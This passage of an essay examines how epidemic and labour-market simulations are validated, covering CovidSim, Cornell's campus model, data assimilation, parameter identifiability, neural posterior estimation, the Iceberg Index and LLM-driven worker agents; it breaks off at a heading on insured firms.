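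The most influential guesses were mostly about how people would behave and how quickly the authorities would act. Unlike the latent period, which biologists could measure by studying patients, compliance with social distancing in Britain could not be measured in advance.

The group also measured how much the code amplified uncertainty by comparing the average relative spread (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of the output with that of the inputs. The output's relative spread was three times that of the inputs in the strict scenario and twice in the looser one. Even a model that simply multiplied 19 independent inputs, each with the same small relative spread, would amplify it by a factor of about 4.4, the square root of 19. So the ratio depends on how many inputs an analyst varies as well as on the code.

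Even with this added spread, the forecasts did not cover the deaths Britain later recorded. The strict scenario clearly predicted too few deaths. The looser one did better but still fit the data poorly, and in both, the simulated epidemic took off too late. Varying the 19 parameters could not correct these errors, because the group held the start of the epidemic, R₀ and the intensive-care thresholds fixed within each scenario. The forecast bands showed how much the results would vary if those assumptions were right, but a reader could easily have mistaken them for the full uncertainty.

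Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, also reran CovidSim with the data that policymakers had in March 2020. The University of Edinburgh, which led the study, announced that the results had verified the original predictions as accurate. This seems to contradict the later analysis, but the Edinburgh study also used real-world data collected after March. The computational scientists cite it as an example of the tuning CovidSim needs to match recorded deaths. A match that depends on such tuning is evidence about the calibration, but little evidence of how good the forecast was when ministers first saw it.

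The Imperial team never claimed that their chosen values would reproduce the deaths of the coming months. Their main conclusions were that Britain would need several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous, and neither depends on whether the strict scenario leads to 8,700 deaths or 17,000. Other decisions, such as how many intensive-care beds a hospital should prepare, do depend on such numbers. In the looser scenario, a single run with the standard settings reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, while reasonable changes to the inputs shortened that to fewer than 200 days. A hospital that relied on the single run could have been badly unprepared.

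### Reopening a university

Cornell's model was compartmental, not agent-based. It counted how many people in each group, such as undergraduates living on campus, were susceptible, infectious, isolated and so on, and drew the number of new infections at random. Frazier, Cashore and colleagues built it in June 2020 for a campus with about 20,500 students and 10,000 employees, and describe it in *Modeling for COVID-19 college reopening decisions* (2022). They did not know how fast the virus would spread among students, how well contact tracing would work, how many infected people would develop symptoms, or how many infections the tests would miss.

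They set a plausible range for each parameter from the evidence then available and ran the model with 2,000 combinations chosen by Latin hypercube sampling. They then fitted a linear equation to the results and calculated how much the number of infections would change if a parameter moved from one end of its range to the other. Several parameters could each shift the forecast by more than 500 infections, while the baseline forecast was about 250, so the model could not give a useful point forecast.

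Frazier and colleagues therefore looked for a testing programme that would control the epidemic whichever plausible values turned out to be true. They converted the ranges into a prior and drew combinations of values from it. Testing twice a week kept infections below 1,000 in all but the most pessimistic scenarios. In those scenarios infections climbed steeply, but testing more than twice a week could hold them down. The team also simulated several rules under which the university would close the campus if cases passed a set number.

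The team also had to work out what would happen if Cornell taught everyone online. Many students had already signed leases in Ithaca, the town around the university, and a survey showed that many planned to come back anyway. Cornell would have found it harder to make these students take tests. The team added four parameters for online teaching and compared it with reopening at 200 combinations of parameter values drawn from the prior, using the same values for both. Reopening led to fewer infections in almost every case, and where it led to more, the difference was small. Cornell reopened in the autumn with frequent compulsory testing.

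About 75 per cent of students returned. Over the academic year, Cornell had fewer than 1,044 infections among students and employees. The autumn total, under 250, was close to the paper's "nominal" scenario, which sets every parameter to the middle of its range, and far below the pessimistic one. Nobody could have used these cases in June, so they were held-out data, and the model appears to have performed very well on them.

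Frazier and colleagues call the close match accidental because the forecast was very sensitive to inputs they did not know. It also differed slightly from the forecast Cornell had used. In the version released in June 2020, the team had set three important parameters to cautious values because they had no time to work out ranges for them, and that version predicted too many infections. In another comparison in the paper, the model follows the year's cases closely in both semesters, but the team had fitted it to those same cases.

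The excessive forecast did little harm to the decision, because if Cornell could cope with the number of infections in a cautious forecast, it could cope with fewer. Troost and colleagues recommend this one-directional reasoning, which lets a model support a good decision even when its numbers are wrong. The reasoning fails when forecasts are too low. In the summer of 2021, with the more contagious Delta variant spreading and social distancing relaxed, the model helped Cornell settle on weekly tests for vaccinated students. Cases grew quickly when the semester began, and within days the university had to test its most sociable students more often, enforce the tests more strictly and hire more contact tracers.

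It is harder to say whether reopening was safer than teaching online, because Cornell did only one of the two. Using the model they had fitted to the year's data, Frazier and colleagues found that online teaching would have done as well only if more than 80 per cent of the returning students had kept taking tests all semester. They consider this unlikely without the power to compel students. They may well be right, but this is a judgement about how students behave, which the recorded infections can't confirm. They also note that Cornell had fewer infections than many universities of similar size that taught only online, but many of those universities lacked Cornell's own testing laboratory, its distance from big cities and its unusually cooperative students.

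The evidence for reopening with frequent testing is good because the team had examined a wide range of conditions in advance and infections stayed low. The claim that online teaching would have been worse rests mainly on the model.

### Correcting a running simulation

Cornell adjusted its policy as test results came in. Modellers can similarly adjust the simulation itself through data assimilation, a technique long used in weather forecasting. They run the simulator forward to the next observation, compare its forecast with the data, correct the simulator, and repeat.

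A correction can change only the state of the simulation, such as the number of people currently infected, or it can change the parameters too. Suppose infections grow by 10 per cent a week, but the simulator assumes 30 per cent. If the modeller resets the number of infected people to the correct figure of 1,000, the forecast for next week is 1,300 instead of 1,100. If she repeats this every week, the simulation will never stray far from the data. But if the data stop after the reset to 1,000, ten weeks later the simulator will have about 13,800 infections when the true number is about 2,600.

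*Score-Based Generative Data Assimilation for Integrating Aggregated Surveillance Data into Agent-Based Models* (Liang, Hauck and colleagues, 2026) tested this difference in an epidemic model with 4,000 agents on a grid. The researchers divided the grid into 100 blocks, each with its own transmission rate and recovery rate, which gave them 200 parameters to estimate. They generated an epidemic with known rates and recorded the infected and resistant people in each block, with random errors of about 10 per cent. Then they tried to track this epidemic with 100 copies of the simulator, whose starting guesses for the rates were deliberately too high.

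Each round of their method works as follows:

1. Run all the copies forward with slightly different parameter values and add up the agents in each block.
2. Correct these counts using the new observations.
3. Compare each copy's original forecast with the corrected counts, and shift the parameter estimates towards the copies that came closest.
4. Change the disease status of randomly chosen agents until every copy agrees with its own corrected counts.

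The last step is necessary because the data contain only totals, while the simulator requires specific agents to be marked as infected. The choice of agents is a guess, and Liang and colleagues don't claim to recover any individual's history.

They compared three versions, none of which received new data after the 30th time step. Uncorrected copies drifted far from the true epidemic. When they corrected only the state, the simulation followed the epidemic closely for 30 steps and then deteriorated rapidly. When they also corrected the parameters, the forecast of the overall totals stayed accurate up to step 100, although errors in individual blocks grew. They found the same pattern in a harder test, with about 6,000 agents moving around a map of part of Toronto and only 100 locations observed.

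The state-only result matters for validation because a simulator that receives frequent corrections can match every new observation while its parameters are badly wrong. Its record during that period is therefore weak evidence for its long-range forecasts. A fairer test withholds the data for as long as the intended forecast will run. For example, a labour ministry that updated a simulation of AI adoption every quarter could check its two-year forecasts only by leaving the simulation uncorrected for two years.

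The full method is less certain to succeed on real epidemics. The test used real Toronto streets, but the simulator generated all the people, infections and observations. The researchers then fitted that same simulator to these data, so its rules were correct by construction. Liang and colleagues say the method needs testing on real surveillance data before anyone relies on it.

### What surveillance can tell apart

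Correcting parameters works only if the data can distinguish one set of values from another, and epidemic data often can't. Koenen, Balvert and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous*, varied four uncertain assumptions in an epidemic simulator. Several scenarios gave realistic numbers of deaths and intensive-care admissions but widely different numbers of infected and immune people. A government that checked such a model only against hospital records would not know how close its population was to immunity.

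Cornell ran into the same difficulty in autumn 2021. Frazier and colleagues wanted to estimate how much vaccines reduced the chance of catching the virus and of passing it on, and how much contact had increased since the rules were relaxed. The early case counts left each of these three quantities uncertain, but showed that their product was probably near 0.4. Because the data determined only the product, as with the incident reports on AI tools, Cornell could not have used the case counts to predict the effect of a better vaccine or a new limit on parties.

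Asaduzzaman (2026), in *Identifiability and Information-Based Inference for Epidemic Transmission Models Under Partial Observation*, works out when this happens for infections that come from two sources. In his model, a susceptible person i catches the disease at the rate

βCᵢ(t) + ξ

where Cᵢ(t) is the number of infectious people that i is in contact with, β is the transmission rate per contact, and ξ is the rate of infection from outside the population. Suppose the average susceptible person has two infectious contacts. If β is 0.10 and ξ is 0.10, the infection rate is 0.30. If β is 0.14 and ξ is 0.02, it is also 0.30. A health authority that sees only the overall rate can't tell these cases apart, although in the first it might restrict travel and in the second it should concentrate on local contacts.

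The two cases give different infection rates when the number of infectious contacts changes. With five, the rates are 0.60 and 0.72. Asaduzzaman proves that when the data depend only on the overall infection rate, β and ξ are identifiable only if average exposure varies over time and the data reveal that variation. The adoption rule for the thousand firms has the same form, with 10 percentage points per neighbour in place of β and 2 per cent in place of ξ. To distinguish imitation from independent decisions, a researcher would need some record of how many of a firm's neighbours used the tool, and when.

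Asaduzzaman also measured how much Fisher information is lost when observation is merely poor. Fisher information measures how sharply the likelihood distinguishes a parameter value from nearby values. He simulated 500 epidemics under each of three levels of surveillance, which differed in how often people reported symptoms, how much of the contact network the researcher could see, and how accurate the records were. The best surveillance kept about 90 per cent of the information in a complete record of the epidemic, the middle level 56 per cent, and the sparsest 25 per cent.

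These percentages are totals over all the parameters, and the losses differed from one parameter to another. Under sparse surveillance, the average 95 per cent interval for β was 0.245 wide against a true value of 0.30, so the data still roughly indicated transmission within the population. For ξ, the interval was 0.08 wide against a true value of 0.03, and the estimates were on average about a quarter too high. A researcher with such data could hardly tell whether outside infection was negligible or twice its real level. Estimates from real surveillance would probably be worse, because Asaduzzaman fitted the same model that had generated his data.

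### Mechanisms that nobody programmed

Better surveillance can improve the estimates of β and ξ, but only because the model includes both parameters. Sobol indices have the same limit, since they divide up the variance in the model's output, and a mechanism missing from the model adds nothing to that variance.

Suppose the true process is Y = X₁ × X₂ × X₃, where X₃ is the share of people who ignore the health rules. The modeller has never thought about such people, so her program in effect sets X₃ to 1. However many runs she makes, she will find first-order sensitivity indices of 3/7 for each of her two inputs and 1/7 for their interaction, which add up to 100 per cent. If X₃ really varies between 0 and 1 like the others, it matters as much as they do, and all three first-order indices are 9/37, or about 24 per cent.

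Park, Kim and Lee (2021), in *Inherently high uncertainty in predicting the time evolution of epidemics*, added a feedback rule to a compartmental model so that people's changes in behaviour alter the transmission rate. Even a behavioural change they describe as relatively small delayed the peak of the epidemic by up to 50 per cent. An analyst who varied every parameter of the model without this rule would not have discovered that the feedback mattered.

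Cornell's modellers correctly found from 2,000 runs that their forecast depended heavily on R₀ and on the quality of the tests. But in the summer of 2020 they did not know that students in fraternities, sororities and varsity sports teams would spread the virus far more than other students, and their model did not put them in a separate group. In hindsight, the modellers found that the most efficient testing plans would have tested these students more often than the rest. They learned about the group from contact tracers, who had asked infected students whom they had met, and in spring 2021 the university began testing these students three times a week.

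## A labour-market model of automation

The effects of automation on jobs appear more slowly than those of an epidemic, and they are harder to trace because a worker who loses a job may soon find another. A simulator therefore has to represent both which jobs are at risk and which jobs displaced workers can move to.

In *Occupational mobility and automation* (2021), del Rio-Chanona and colleagues built an agent-based model of automation in the US labour market that runs entirely on fixed rules. In *Neural Network-Based Parameter Estimation of a Labour Market Agent-Based Model* (2026), Lopes Alves, Dyer and colleagues used it to test a way of fitting such models with neural networks.

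### Vacancies and feasible moves

For each occupation, the model counts the employed, the unemployed who last worked in it, the vacancies and the demand for labour. Three parameters, the same for every occupation, control how these numbers change. The separation rate, δᵤ, sets how often employed workers lose their jobs. The vacancy rate, δᵥ, sets how many posts employers open for each worker they have. The third, r, is the probability that a worker stays in the same occupation. In an occupation with 1,000 employees, a separation rate of 2 per cent and a vacancy rate of 1 per cent, 20 people lose their jobs in one step and employers open 10 posts.

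A matrix gives the probability of moving from each occupation to every other, and these probabilities form a network of feasible moves. Suppose automation puts 100 accounts clerks out of work while hospitals advertise 100 nursing posts. Clerks rarely become nurses, so the clerks stay unemployed and the posts stay empty. If the vacancies were for payroll officers, most of the clerks would soon be back at work.

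Each occupation also has a probability of automation. The automation shock shifts demand away from occupations where this probability is high, and workers then move through the network until the market reaches a new steady state.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues calibrated the model to the Beveridge curve, which describes how vacancies rise and unemployment falls in a boom, and the reverse in a recession. They found that the network strongly affects unemployment, because workers in some occupations have few other occupations to move to. If automation mainly hits low-wage jobs, these network effects also tend to raise long-term unemployment among low-wage workers.

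The Beveridge curve is weak evidence for that finding because it plots only two national totals, and economies with quite different networks could produce much the same curve. The finding depends more on the matrix of job moves. In the US version that Lopes Alves and colleagues ran, the matrix and the size of each occupation are measured from the Current Population Survey for 2010 to 2017. But the model assumes that people will keep making the same kinds of moves after a shock that may close off some of the jobs they used to move into. The automation probabilities are estimates, and nobody has yet observed the shock they describe.

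### Learning to work backwards

Lopes Alves and colleagues wanted a posterior for the three parameters. They used neural posterior estimation, which trains a neural network to work backwards from a simulator's output to the parameters that produced it:

1. Draw parameter values θ from the prior.
2. Run the simulator with them and record the output x.
3. Repeat until there are enough pairs of θ and x.
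4. Train a network that takes in x and returns a probability distribution over θ, written q(θ | x).
5. Give the trained network the observed data, and take the distribution it returns as the posterior.

Training adjusts the network to make this sum over all the simulated pairs as large as possible:

Σ log q(θᵣ | xᵣ)

The network scores well if it gives high probability to the values that produced each output. The logarithm penalises overconfidence. Suppose a certain level of unemployment comes equally often from a separation rate of 1 per cent and one of 3 per cent. A network that gives each rate a probability of 0.5 scores −0.69 on average. One that gives the first rate a probability of 0.9 averages −1.20, because its score is very low whenever the second rate is the right one. The network that reports the true posterior gets the best possible average score.

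This method learns from every simulation run, whereas approximate Bayesian computation discards runs whose output is too far from the data. The network produces the posterior distribution using a normalising flow, which bends and stretches a simple bell curve in reversible steps. The result can have several peaks or a long ridge, as it should when different parameter values fit the data equally well. Once trained, the network can draw from the posterior without running the simulator again.

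### Hand-picked and learned summaries

A single run of the US model produces over a million numbers (four indicators for 464 occupations over 600 steps), so the method has to summarise them. Lopes Alves and colleagues first tried ten standard statistics: the minimum, maximum, mean, variance, three quartiles and three autocorrelations. According to their description, they calculated these separately for each time step, across all occupations and indicators together. If so, the mean combines employed workers with vacancies, and the autocorrelations compare neighbouring entries in a list rather than successive time steps. Other statistics would probably summarise the run better.

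They then train a second, recurrent network to learn the summary. It processes the time steps in order and compresses them into a short list of numbers that help predict the parameters.

The comparison of the two approaches used an invented labour market with ten occupations. With hand-picked statistics, the posterior was broad, but the true separation rate lay in a region of high probability. The posterior also showed a relation between the separation and vacancy rates that the original description of the model had not mentioned. With learned summaries, the posterior was much narrower and peaked close to the true values of all three parameters.

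Simulation-based calibration, the rank test that Horii and colleagues used on epidemic models, seemed to favour the hand-picked statistics, for which the ranks were close to uniform. Lopes Alves and colleagues call this surprising, but it is less so given that even a method that ignored the data would pass the test. Poor summaries can give a posterior that is broad but still well calibrated.

With learned summaries, the true values ranked too often in the middle of the draws, as usually happens when a posterior is too wide. Lopes Alves and colleagues conclude that the posterior was too narrow, but that would push the ranks towards the two ends, as it did in the epidemic model. The learned summaries therefore seem to have given the more informative of the two posteriors, though it was still wider than necessary. A modeller who accepted the published conclusion would widen her intervals instead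 of narrowing them.

For the full US market, Lopes Alves and colleagues used learned summaries and simulated about 78 years, introducing the automation shock after 30 years. The posterior correlations between the three parameters were weak, at 0.24 between the separation and vacancy rates and about −0.2 between r and each of the others. This is encouraging because a strong correlation would have meant that the data mainly determined some combination of the two parameters.

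The remaining uncertainty affected the results. Lopes Alves and colleagues fixed r at 0.55 and ran the model with 100 pairs of values for the other two rates, all from the most probable part of the posterior. The runs fell into three patterns, from a stable market to a turbulent one in which employers created and destroyed many jobs at the same time. Unemployment tended to be higher in the turbulent runs. A ministry that ran only the best-fitting pair would have seen just one of these patterns.

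They also wanted to fit the model to records of individual job moves, which would show directly how workers use the network. For 1,000 simulations of the US market, these records alone would take up about 243 gigabytes. Even a reduced version left too little memory to train the neural network, so they had to give up.

### Recovering known parameters

Lopes Alves and colleagues had no real time series of the four indicators, so for all these tests they ran the simulator with the parameter values from the 2021 paper and treated the output as the observed data. The US version uses real data on the workforce and job moves, but the time series given to the estimator were still simulated.

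This is a good way to test an estimator, because a method that can't find the parameters when the model is exactly right and the record is complete won't find them in a real labour market. The test also gives an optimistic bound on how precisely data can determine the parameters. The posterior above came from every indicator in every occupation, observed about every seven weeks for 78 years. Real statistics are much sparser, so they would normally leave more uncertainty.

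But like simulation-based calibration, the test can't show whether the model's rules are right. Suppose a market has one occupation and 1,000 people, 950 of them employed. At each step, 2 per cent of the employed lose their jobs and 38 per cent of the jobless find one. That is 19 people in each direction, so the number of jobless people stays at 50. Suppose also that ten of the 50 have temporarily stopped looking for work, and that official statistics don't count such people as unemployed. The modeller then sees only 40 unemployed people. If her model has no category for people who stop looking, and she has the job-finding rate right, she will estimate a separation rate of about 1.6 per cent instead of 2.

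The model with the wrong rate fits the count of 40 perfectly. More pseudo-data would not expose the mistake, because simulated workers never stop looking for work. The estimator could therefore pass every test in the previous section and still be wrong by a fifth when first applied to real data. Lopes Alves and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of real job-transition data limited their validation. Their results support using the estimator but add no evidence that the 2021 parameter values describe American workers.

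### Using a trained estimator in a new setting

A trained estimator can also fail when the economy changes. It has learned how outputs relate to parameters in its training simulations, and an automated labour market may not resemble them. *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models* (Zhang, Li and Tang, 2026) cites earlier work showing that accuracy can fall substantially when the data come from a different process than the training data.

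Their own experiments show a milder effect. One used a financial market in which some traders expect the price to return to its fundamental value and others follow recent trends. They trained an estimator on this market, then applied it to a new version in which traders switched more readily between the two strategies. Intervals that should have contained the true value 90 per cent of the time did so 87, 92 and 83 per cent of the time for the three parameters. An estimator trained from scratch on the new market achieved 86, 92 and 90 per cent. The sampling error is about three percentage points, so the two estimators differ noticeably only on the third parameter.

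These figures may overstate the old estimator's performance, because it produced intervals for only 77 of the 100 test cases, while the new one produced them for 95. However, the change in the traders' behaviour may not explain the whole shortfall. The old estimator was trained mainly on parameter values that suited one particular set of observations, so it might also have performed poorly on other data from the old market.

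Zhang, Li and Tang also adapted the old estimator with 2,500 runs of the new simulator, a quarter of the number originally used to train it. Coverage was then between 85 and 93 per cent, depending on the parameter and the form of adaptation. This saves computing time, but it requires a simulator of the new market. A labour economist could adapt her estimator to a higher separation rate she knew about, but not to a change in how people look for work that she was unaware of.

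The same team reduced the number of simulator runs further in *Simulation-Efficient Double-Flow Neural Posterior Estimation for Agent-Based Models* (Zhang, Li and Tang, 2026). They trained another network to imitate summaries of the simulator's output and added these imitations to the training data. In an asset-pricing model, this cut simulator runs by 90 per cent and, in some configurations, still brought the posterior closer to a reliable reference than the standard method did. However, the approach can only reproduce what the simulator already contains.

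### Gradients through discrete choices

Another way to fit a simulator is to calculate how its output responds to a small change in each parameter. These rates of change make up the gradient, which shows how to adjust the parameters to bring the output closer to the data, so the search needs far fewer runs than trial and error. Developers of neural networks compute gradients by automatic differentiation, in which the computer breaks a program into elementary operations and combines their rates of change using the chain rule.

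Agent-based models are hard to search by following slopes because their agents make discrete choices. Suppose a worker has job offers at $510 and $500 a week and takes the better-paid one. She makes the same choice if the lower offer rises by $1 but switches if it rises by $11. The slope of her choice with respect to the lower offer is therefore zero everywhere except at the switching point, where it doesn't exist, so it can't guide the search.

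Quera-Bofarull, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models*, leave the simulation itself unchanged and use a smooth substitute only when calculating the gradient. For a choice between several options, the substitute is the softmax function:

weight of option i = exp(wᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ / τ)

Here wᵢ is the wage in job i, and the temperature τ sets how smooth the choice is. With τ at $10, the two jobs have weights of 73 and 27 per cent. If the lower offer rises by $1, its weight goes up by about two percentage points. The simulated worker still takes the $510 job, but the gradient now reflects the other job's slightly greater appeal.

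Random events cause a similar problem. A program might draw a number between 0 and 1 and dismiss a worker if it is below 0.02. A tiny change in the 0.02 almost never alters the outcome for any one worker, although among 1,000 workers each extra percentage point means ten more dismissals on average. The simplest remedy is the straight-through estimator, which treats the random outcome as the probability when calculating the slope. Quera-Bofarull and colleagues explain that this works well when chance events average out over a large population. It can be badly biased when a single event changes the course of the simulation.

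Gumbel-softmax, a more flexible substitute, has a temperature that the modeller must tune. Quera-Bofarull and colleagues tested it on a random walk whose true gradient they could calculate. At a low temperature, the estimates were right on average but varied widely from run to run. At a high temperature, they varied little but moved further from the true gradient with every step, which would be a serious fault in a labour model that runs for 600 steps. An intermediate temperature worked well. Another method, which is unbiased, tracks the small chance that a change in a parameter would have flipped a random draw, and what would have followed. Its estimates can be very noisy because the program can follow only a few of the possible flips.

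The researchers checked their gradients against the slow method of changing each parameter slightly and running the model again. In a model of workers who stay in a firm, join a friend's or start their own, the methods agreed closely for all eight parameters. In Sugarscape, a toy model of agents gathering sugar, they agreed for the agents' appetite and starting wealth, but their estimates for how far the agents could see diverged over time.

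Quera-Bofarull and colleagues suggest that the true effect was small and that such categories are hard to differentiate. Their program also ignores the indirect effect of an agent seeing further, which leads it to different places where it has different choices. This kind of effect would be hard to leave out of a labour market model. A clerk who retrains as a payroll officer can reach new vacancies, and a gradient that missed those vacancies would understate the value of the training.

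For sensitivity analysis, the slow method needs two runs per parameter, repeated many times to average out chance. Automatic differentiation can estimate every slope from a single run. But the slopes apply only near the parameter values used in that run, so they can mislead in the same way as varying one parameter at a time. Calculating slopes at many points gives a fuller picture but reduces the computation saved.

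Chopra reports that this approach cut calibration time from 100,000 hours to 20 minutes in a simulation of COVID-19 among 8.4 million New Yorkers. His table lists this as a 3,000-fold improvement, but the times in it differ by a factor of 300,000, so the exact figure is doubtful. Even a 3,000-fold speedup would let modellers fit simulations that now require too much computation to calibrate, but it would not help them distinguish between two sets of rules that fit the same data.

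### Project Iceberg and 151 million workers

Chopra's software also underlies Project Iceberg, a simulation of the US workforce. *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) represents 151 million workers in 923 occupations and about 3,000 counties. It describes their jobs using more than 32,000 skills and matches these with the abilities of over 13,000 AI tools.

The main result is an exposure index, which measures the wage value of the skills that AI tools can technically perform. In computing and technology jobs, this is 2.2 per cent of the value of all US wages, or about $211 billion. Chopra and colleagues apply the same method to administrative, financial and professional work and get 11.7 per cent, or about $1.2 trillion. The paper does not simulate how workers and firms respond to AI, leaving that to future work, so it contains no forecast to compare with later employment.

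Chopra and colleagues report two validation tests in the main text. In the appendix, they describe the data and explain how a language model matched tools to skills. They used 600 occupations as examples for the model and kept 300 to validate the matching, but the appendix doesn't give the accuracy for those 300. That figure would have been useful because every value of the index depends on the matching.

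The first test is whether people move between occupations with similar skills. In the text, 85 per cent of common career moves connect occupations that the method rates as highly similar. This measures recall, so a method that rated every pair as highly similar would score 100 per cent. In a figure caption, however, the 85 per cent is the share of highly similar pairs that match observed moves. Both the skill profiles and the career moves come from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, so the test may be less independent than it seems. At best, it supports the method's ratings of which jobs are alike, much as the survey data support the network in the occupational mobility model, but it doesn't test whether AI can do the work.

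The second test compares each state's exposure with its use of Anthropic's Claude models. Chopra and colleagues sorted the states into three groups by each measure and found that 69 per cent fell into the same group both times. Random sorting into groups of the same sizes would give about 37 per cent, so the two measures are related. But the test uses only the 2.2 per cent index for technology jobs. It shows that people in states with many technology workers tend to use Claude more, but it does not test the larger and more surprising figure of 11.7 per cent.

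Where the measures disagreed, exposure was higher than usage in 18 per cent of states and lower in 13 per cent, a difference of two or three states. Chopra and colleagues take this to suggest that the index measures exposure before adoption occurs. But an index that overestimated exposure in Texas would also show high exposure and low usage there, and only later data could distinguish between the two explanations.

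Even a perfect measure of exposure would not predict job losses. Suppose AI takes over 40 per cent of the work in a firm with 100 employees, so 60 people can do what 100 did. If customers want no more than before, 40 jobs disappear. If lower prices raise demand by two thirds, the firm still needs all 100 employees, and if demand doubles, it needs 120. Exposure is 40 per cent in all three cases. Chopra and colleagues state that their index does not predict job losses, the timing of adoption or the net effect on employment. The index could be an input to a forecast, as the automation probabilities are in the occupational mobility model. Validating the forecast would require evidence on how firms and customers respond.

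### The gap in young workers' employment

The best-known candidate for such evidence comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 13 per cent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Their August 2026 update puts employment among workers of this age in the most exposed jobs 19 per cent below that of their peers. Its title begins "No Widespread Displacement", so the economists are not describing a collapse in overall employment.

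The gap is a relative measure. It would be 19 per cent if employment fell by that much in exposed jobs and stayed level elsewhere, or if it stayed level in exposed jobs and grew by 23 per cent elsewhere. A modeller who calibrates a simulator to the gap needs both employment series, because the gap alone could lead her to simulate dismissals that never happened.

Economists also dispute how much of the gap is due to remote work instead of AI. The two are hard to separate because many jobs that AI tools can help with are office jobs that people can do from home. If firms find it harder to train beginners remotely, they might hire fewer of them for these jobs even without AI.

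A simulator could reproduce the gap under either explanation. In one version, AI alone lowers young people's employment in exposed jobs by 19 per cent. In another, AI lowers it by 10 per cent and remote work lowers the remainder by another 10 per cent, which produces the same gap (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). If firms brought all their junior staff back to the office, and this fully reversed the effect of remote work, the gap would stay at 19 per cent in the first version and shrink to 10 per cent in the second. A ministry that calibrated only one version would see a perfect fit and have no reason to suspect that the other fitted equally well.

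Comparing different kinds of exposed jobs would help more than fitting the overall gap more closely. Some jobs exposed to AI, such as hotel receptionist, must be done on site. If AI affects these jobs as much as other exposed jobs, the first version predicts a gap of 19 per cent among young people in them, and the second predicts 10 per cent. Checking this would require payroll records that show where people work as well as what they do.

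## Language models as workers and firms

In the occupational mobility model, written rules determine who loses a job and who finds a new one. Two hybrid simulators from 2026 instead use LLM-driven agents, which are simulated actors whose decisions come largely from prompting a large language model. *Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* simulates 1,000 workers in China, and *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* simulates 300 firms that can adopt AI tools and insure against their failures.

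### A thousand simulated workers

Each worker has an age group, a wage, a type of occupation (routine, manual, cognitive or managerial) and a level of exposure to AI (low, medium or high). Once per simulated year, the program sends the language model a description of the worker's situation in a few sentences. For a highly exposed worker, the description includes "Your job is being rapidly replaced by AI." The model answers with one word: Resist (stay put), Migrate (change occupation), Upgrade (learn AI skills) or Exit (stop working).

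In the main run, which used the model GLM-4-Flash, the average wage of the best-paid tenth rose from 247,000 to 379,000 yuan in five years, while that of the worst-paid tenth rose from 47,000 to 50,000. The ratio between the two averages rose from 5.27 to 7.66.

The paper checks the starting population against official Chinese statistics. All shares, such as those of age groups and occupations, are within 5 percentage points of their targets, and average wages are within 5 per cent. Close agreement is to be expected, because the program drew the workers from those same statistics. With 1,000 random draws, chance alone will typically put a group that should make up 30 per cent of the population off by about 1.5 points. One target, 13.8 per cent unemployment among people in their twenties, isn't an official figure. The designers got it by assuming that unemployment in this group is three times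 the national rate of 4.6 per cent.

The match verifies that the sampling works, but it can't validate the dynamics, because no simulated worker has made a decision yet. A program in which every worker doubled her wage each year could start from the same population. To test the dynamics, the researchers could start with the workforce of 2015, run the rules on retraining and job search for ten years, and compare the simulated wages with those recorded in 2025.

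### How much of the gap the rules imply

A successful upgrade multiplies a worker's wage by 1.21. The figure comes from research at Oxford and Copenhagen, which found that people with AI skills earn about 21 per cent more than average. That finding compares different people at one moment, but the simulation lets the same worker gain 21 per cent again every year. Five upgrades in a row would multiply a worker's wage by 2.6. The 1,000 workers completed 1,673 upgrades in five years, so at least 673 of these went to workers who had already had one.

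This rule creates inequality even among identical workers. Suppose everyone starts on the same wage and tries to upgrade every year, with a 50 per cent chance of success, and each failure permanently lowers the wage by 5 per cent. After five years, the luckiest tenth will earn 2.4 times as much as the unluckiest tenth.

In the main run, roughly seven in ten employed workers tried to upgrade each year, and 51 per cent of attempts succeeded. If success were unrelated to pay and wages followed a log-normal distribution, luck in upgrading alone would widen the ratio from 5.27 to about 6.4. If the cost of a failure lasted only one year, the ratio would reach about 6.1. Luck under this rule is therefore enough to explain between a third and a half of the widening. The rest could easily arise if better-paid workers succeed more often, and the paper does describe the low-paid workers as having less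 capacity to learn. For example, if the top tenth completed two upgrades and the bottom tenth none, the ratio would be 5.27 × 1.21², or 7.7.

Two more parameters apply to highly exposed workers, nearly all of whom start in routine jobs. Each year they have a 54 per cent chance of moving or leaving, and those who stay lose 25 per cent of their wage. A routine worker on 80,000 yuan who stays for two years ends up with 45,000. For the 25 per cent cut, the paper cites *The Gender Gap in Earnings Losses after Job Displacement*, whose title indicates that it studies people who lost their jobs. The simulation applies the cut to workers who keep theirs.

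The 54 per cent is an estimate of the share of Chinese jobs that AI could replace "over the coming decades", but the simulation applies it every year. At that rate, we would expect about four of the 180 workers who start in highly exposed jobs to remain in them after five years (180 × 0.46⁵), and the simulation ended with one. This arithmetic gives nearly the same result without a language model, although the paper presents the shift away from exposed jobs as a demonstration of the model's flexibility. If the 54 per cent were spread evenly over twenty years, the annual chance would be 3.8 per cent and about 148 of the 180 would remain after five years.

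The most informative check in the paper is a set of 30 repeated runs with AI shocks switched on or off. The ratio ended at an average of 7.31 with the shocks on and 6.40 with them off. If these runs also started near 5.27, more than half of the widening happened without AI shocks. When the researchers replaced the language model with random choices, the ratio was 5.68 with AI shocks and 5.77 without. The simulated effect of AI on the wage gap therefore depends on the language model's choices, which the paper doesn't compare with those of Chinese workers.

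Three other language models, given the same population and rules, produced ratios of 8.78 (Qwen3), 9.49 (Llama 3.1) and 9.82 (DeepSeek-V4). The gap widened with all four models, as the paper stresses, but the simulation's rules widen it even without AI. The highest and lowest of the four ratios differ by 2.2, more than twice the 0.9 effect of AI estimated from the repeated runs.

The researchers also varied the wage gain from upgrading and the chance of finding a new job. The gap widened at every setting, even with no wage gain, so other rules must also widen it. They did not vary the 25 or 54 per cent figures.

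They used the simulator to test a training subsidy of 3,000 yuan for workers who earn less than 80,000. At least 93 per cent of eligible workers took it up each year, and from the third year the ratio was lower than without the subsidy. The paper also reports about 50 times as many workers in highly exposed jobs, but this is only about 50 people, because the main run ended with one such worker. The paper fairly describes its findings as evidence about mechanisms, not validated forecasts. A ministry would still need to consider that the benefit of training in this model is largely the 21 per cent that the designers put in.

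### Three hundred firms with and without insurance

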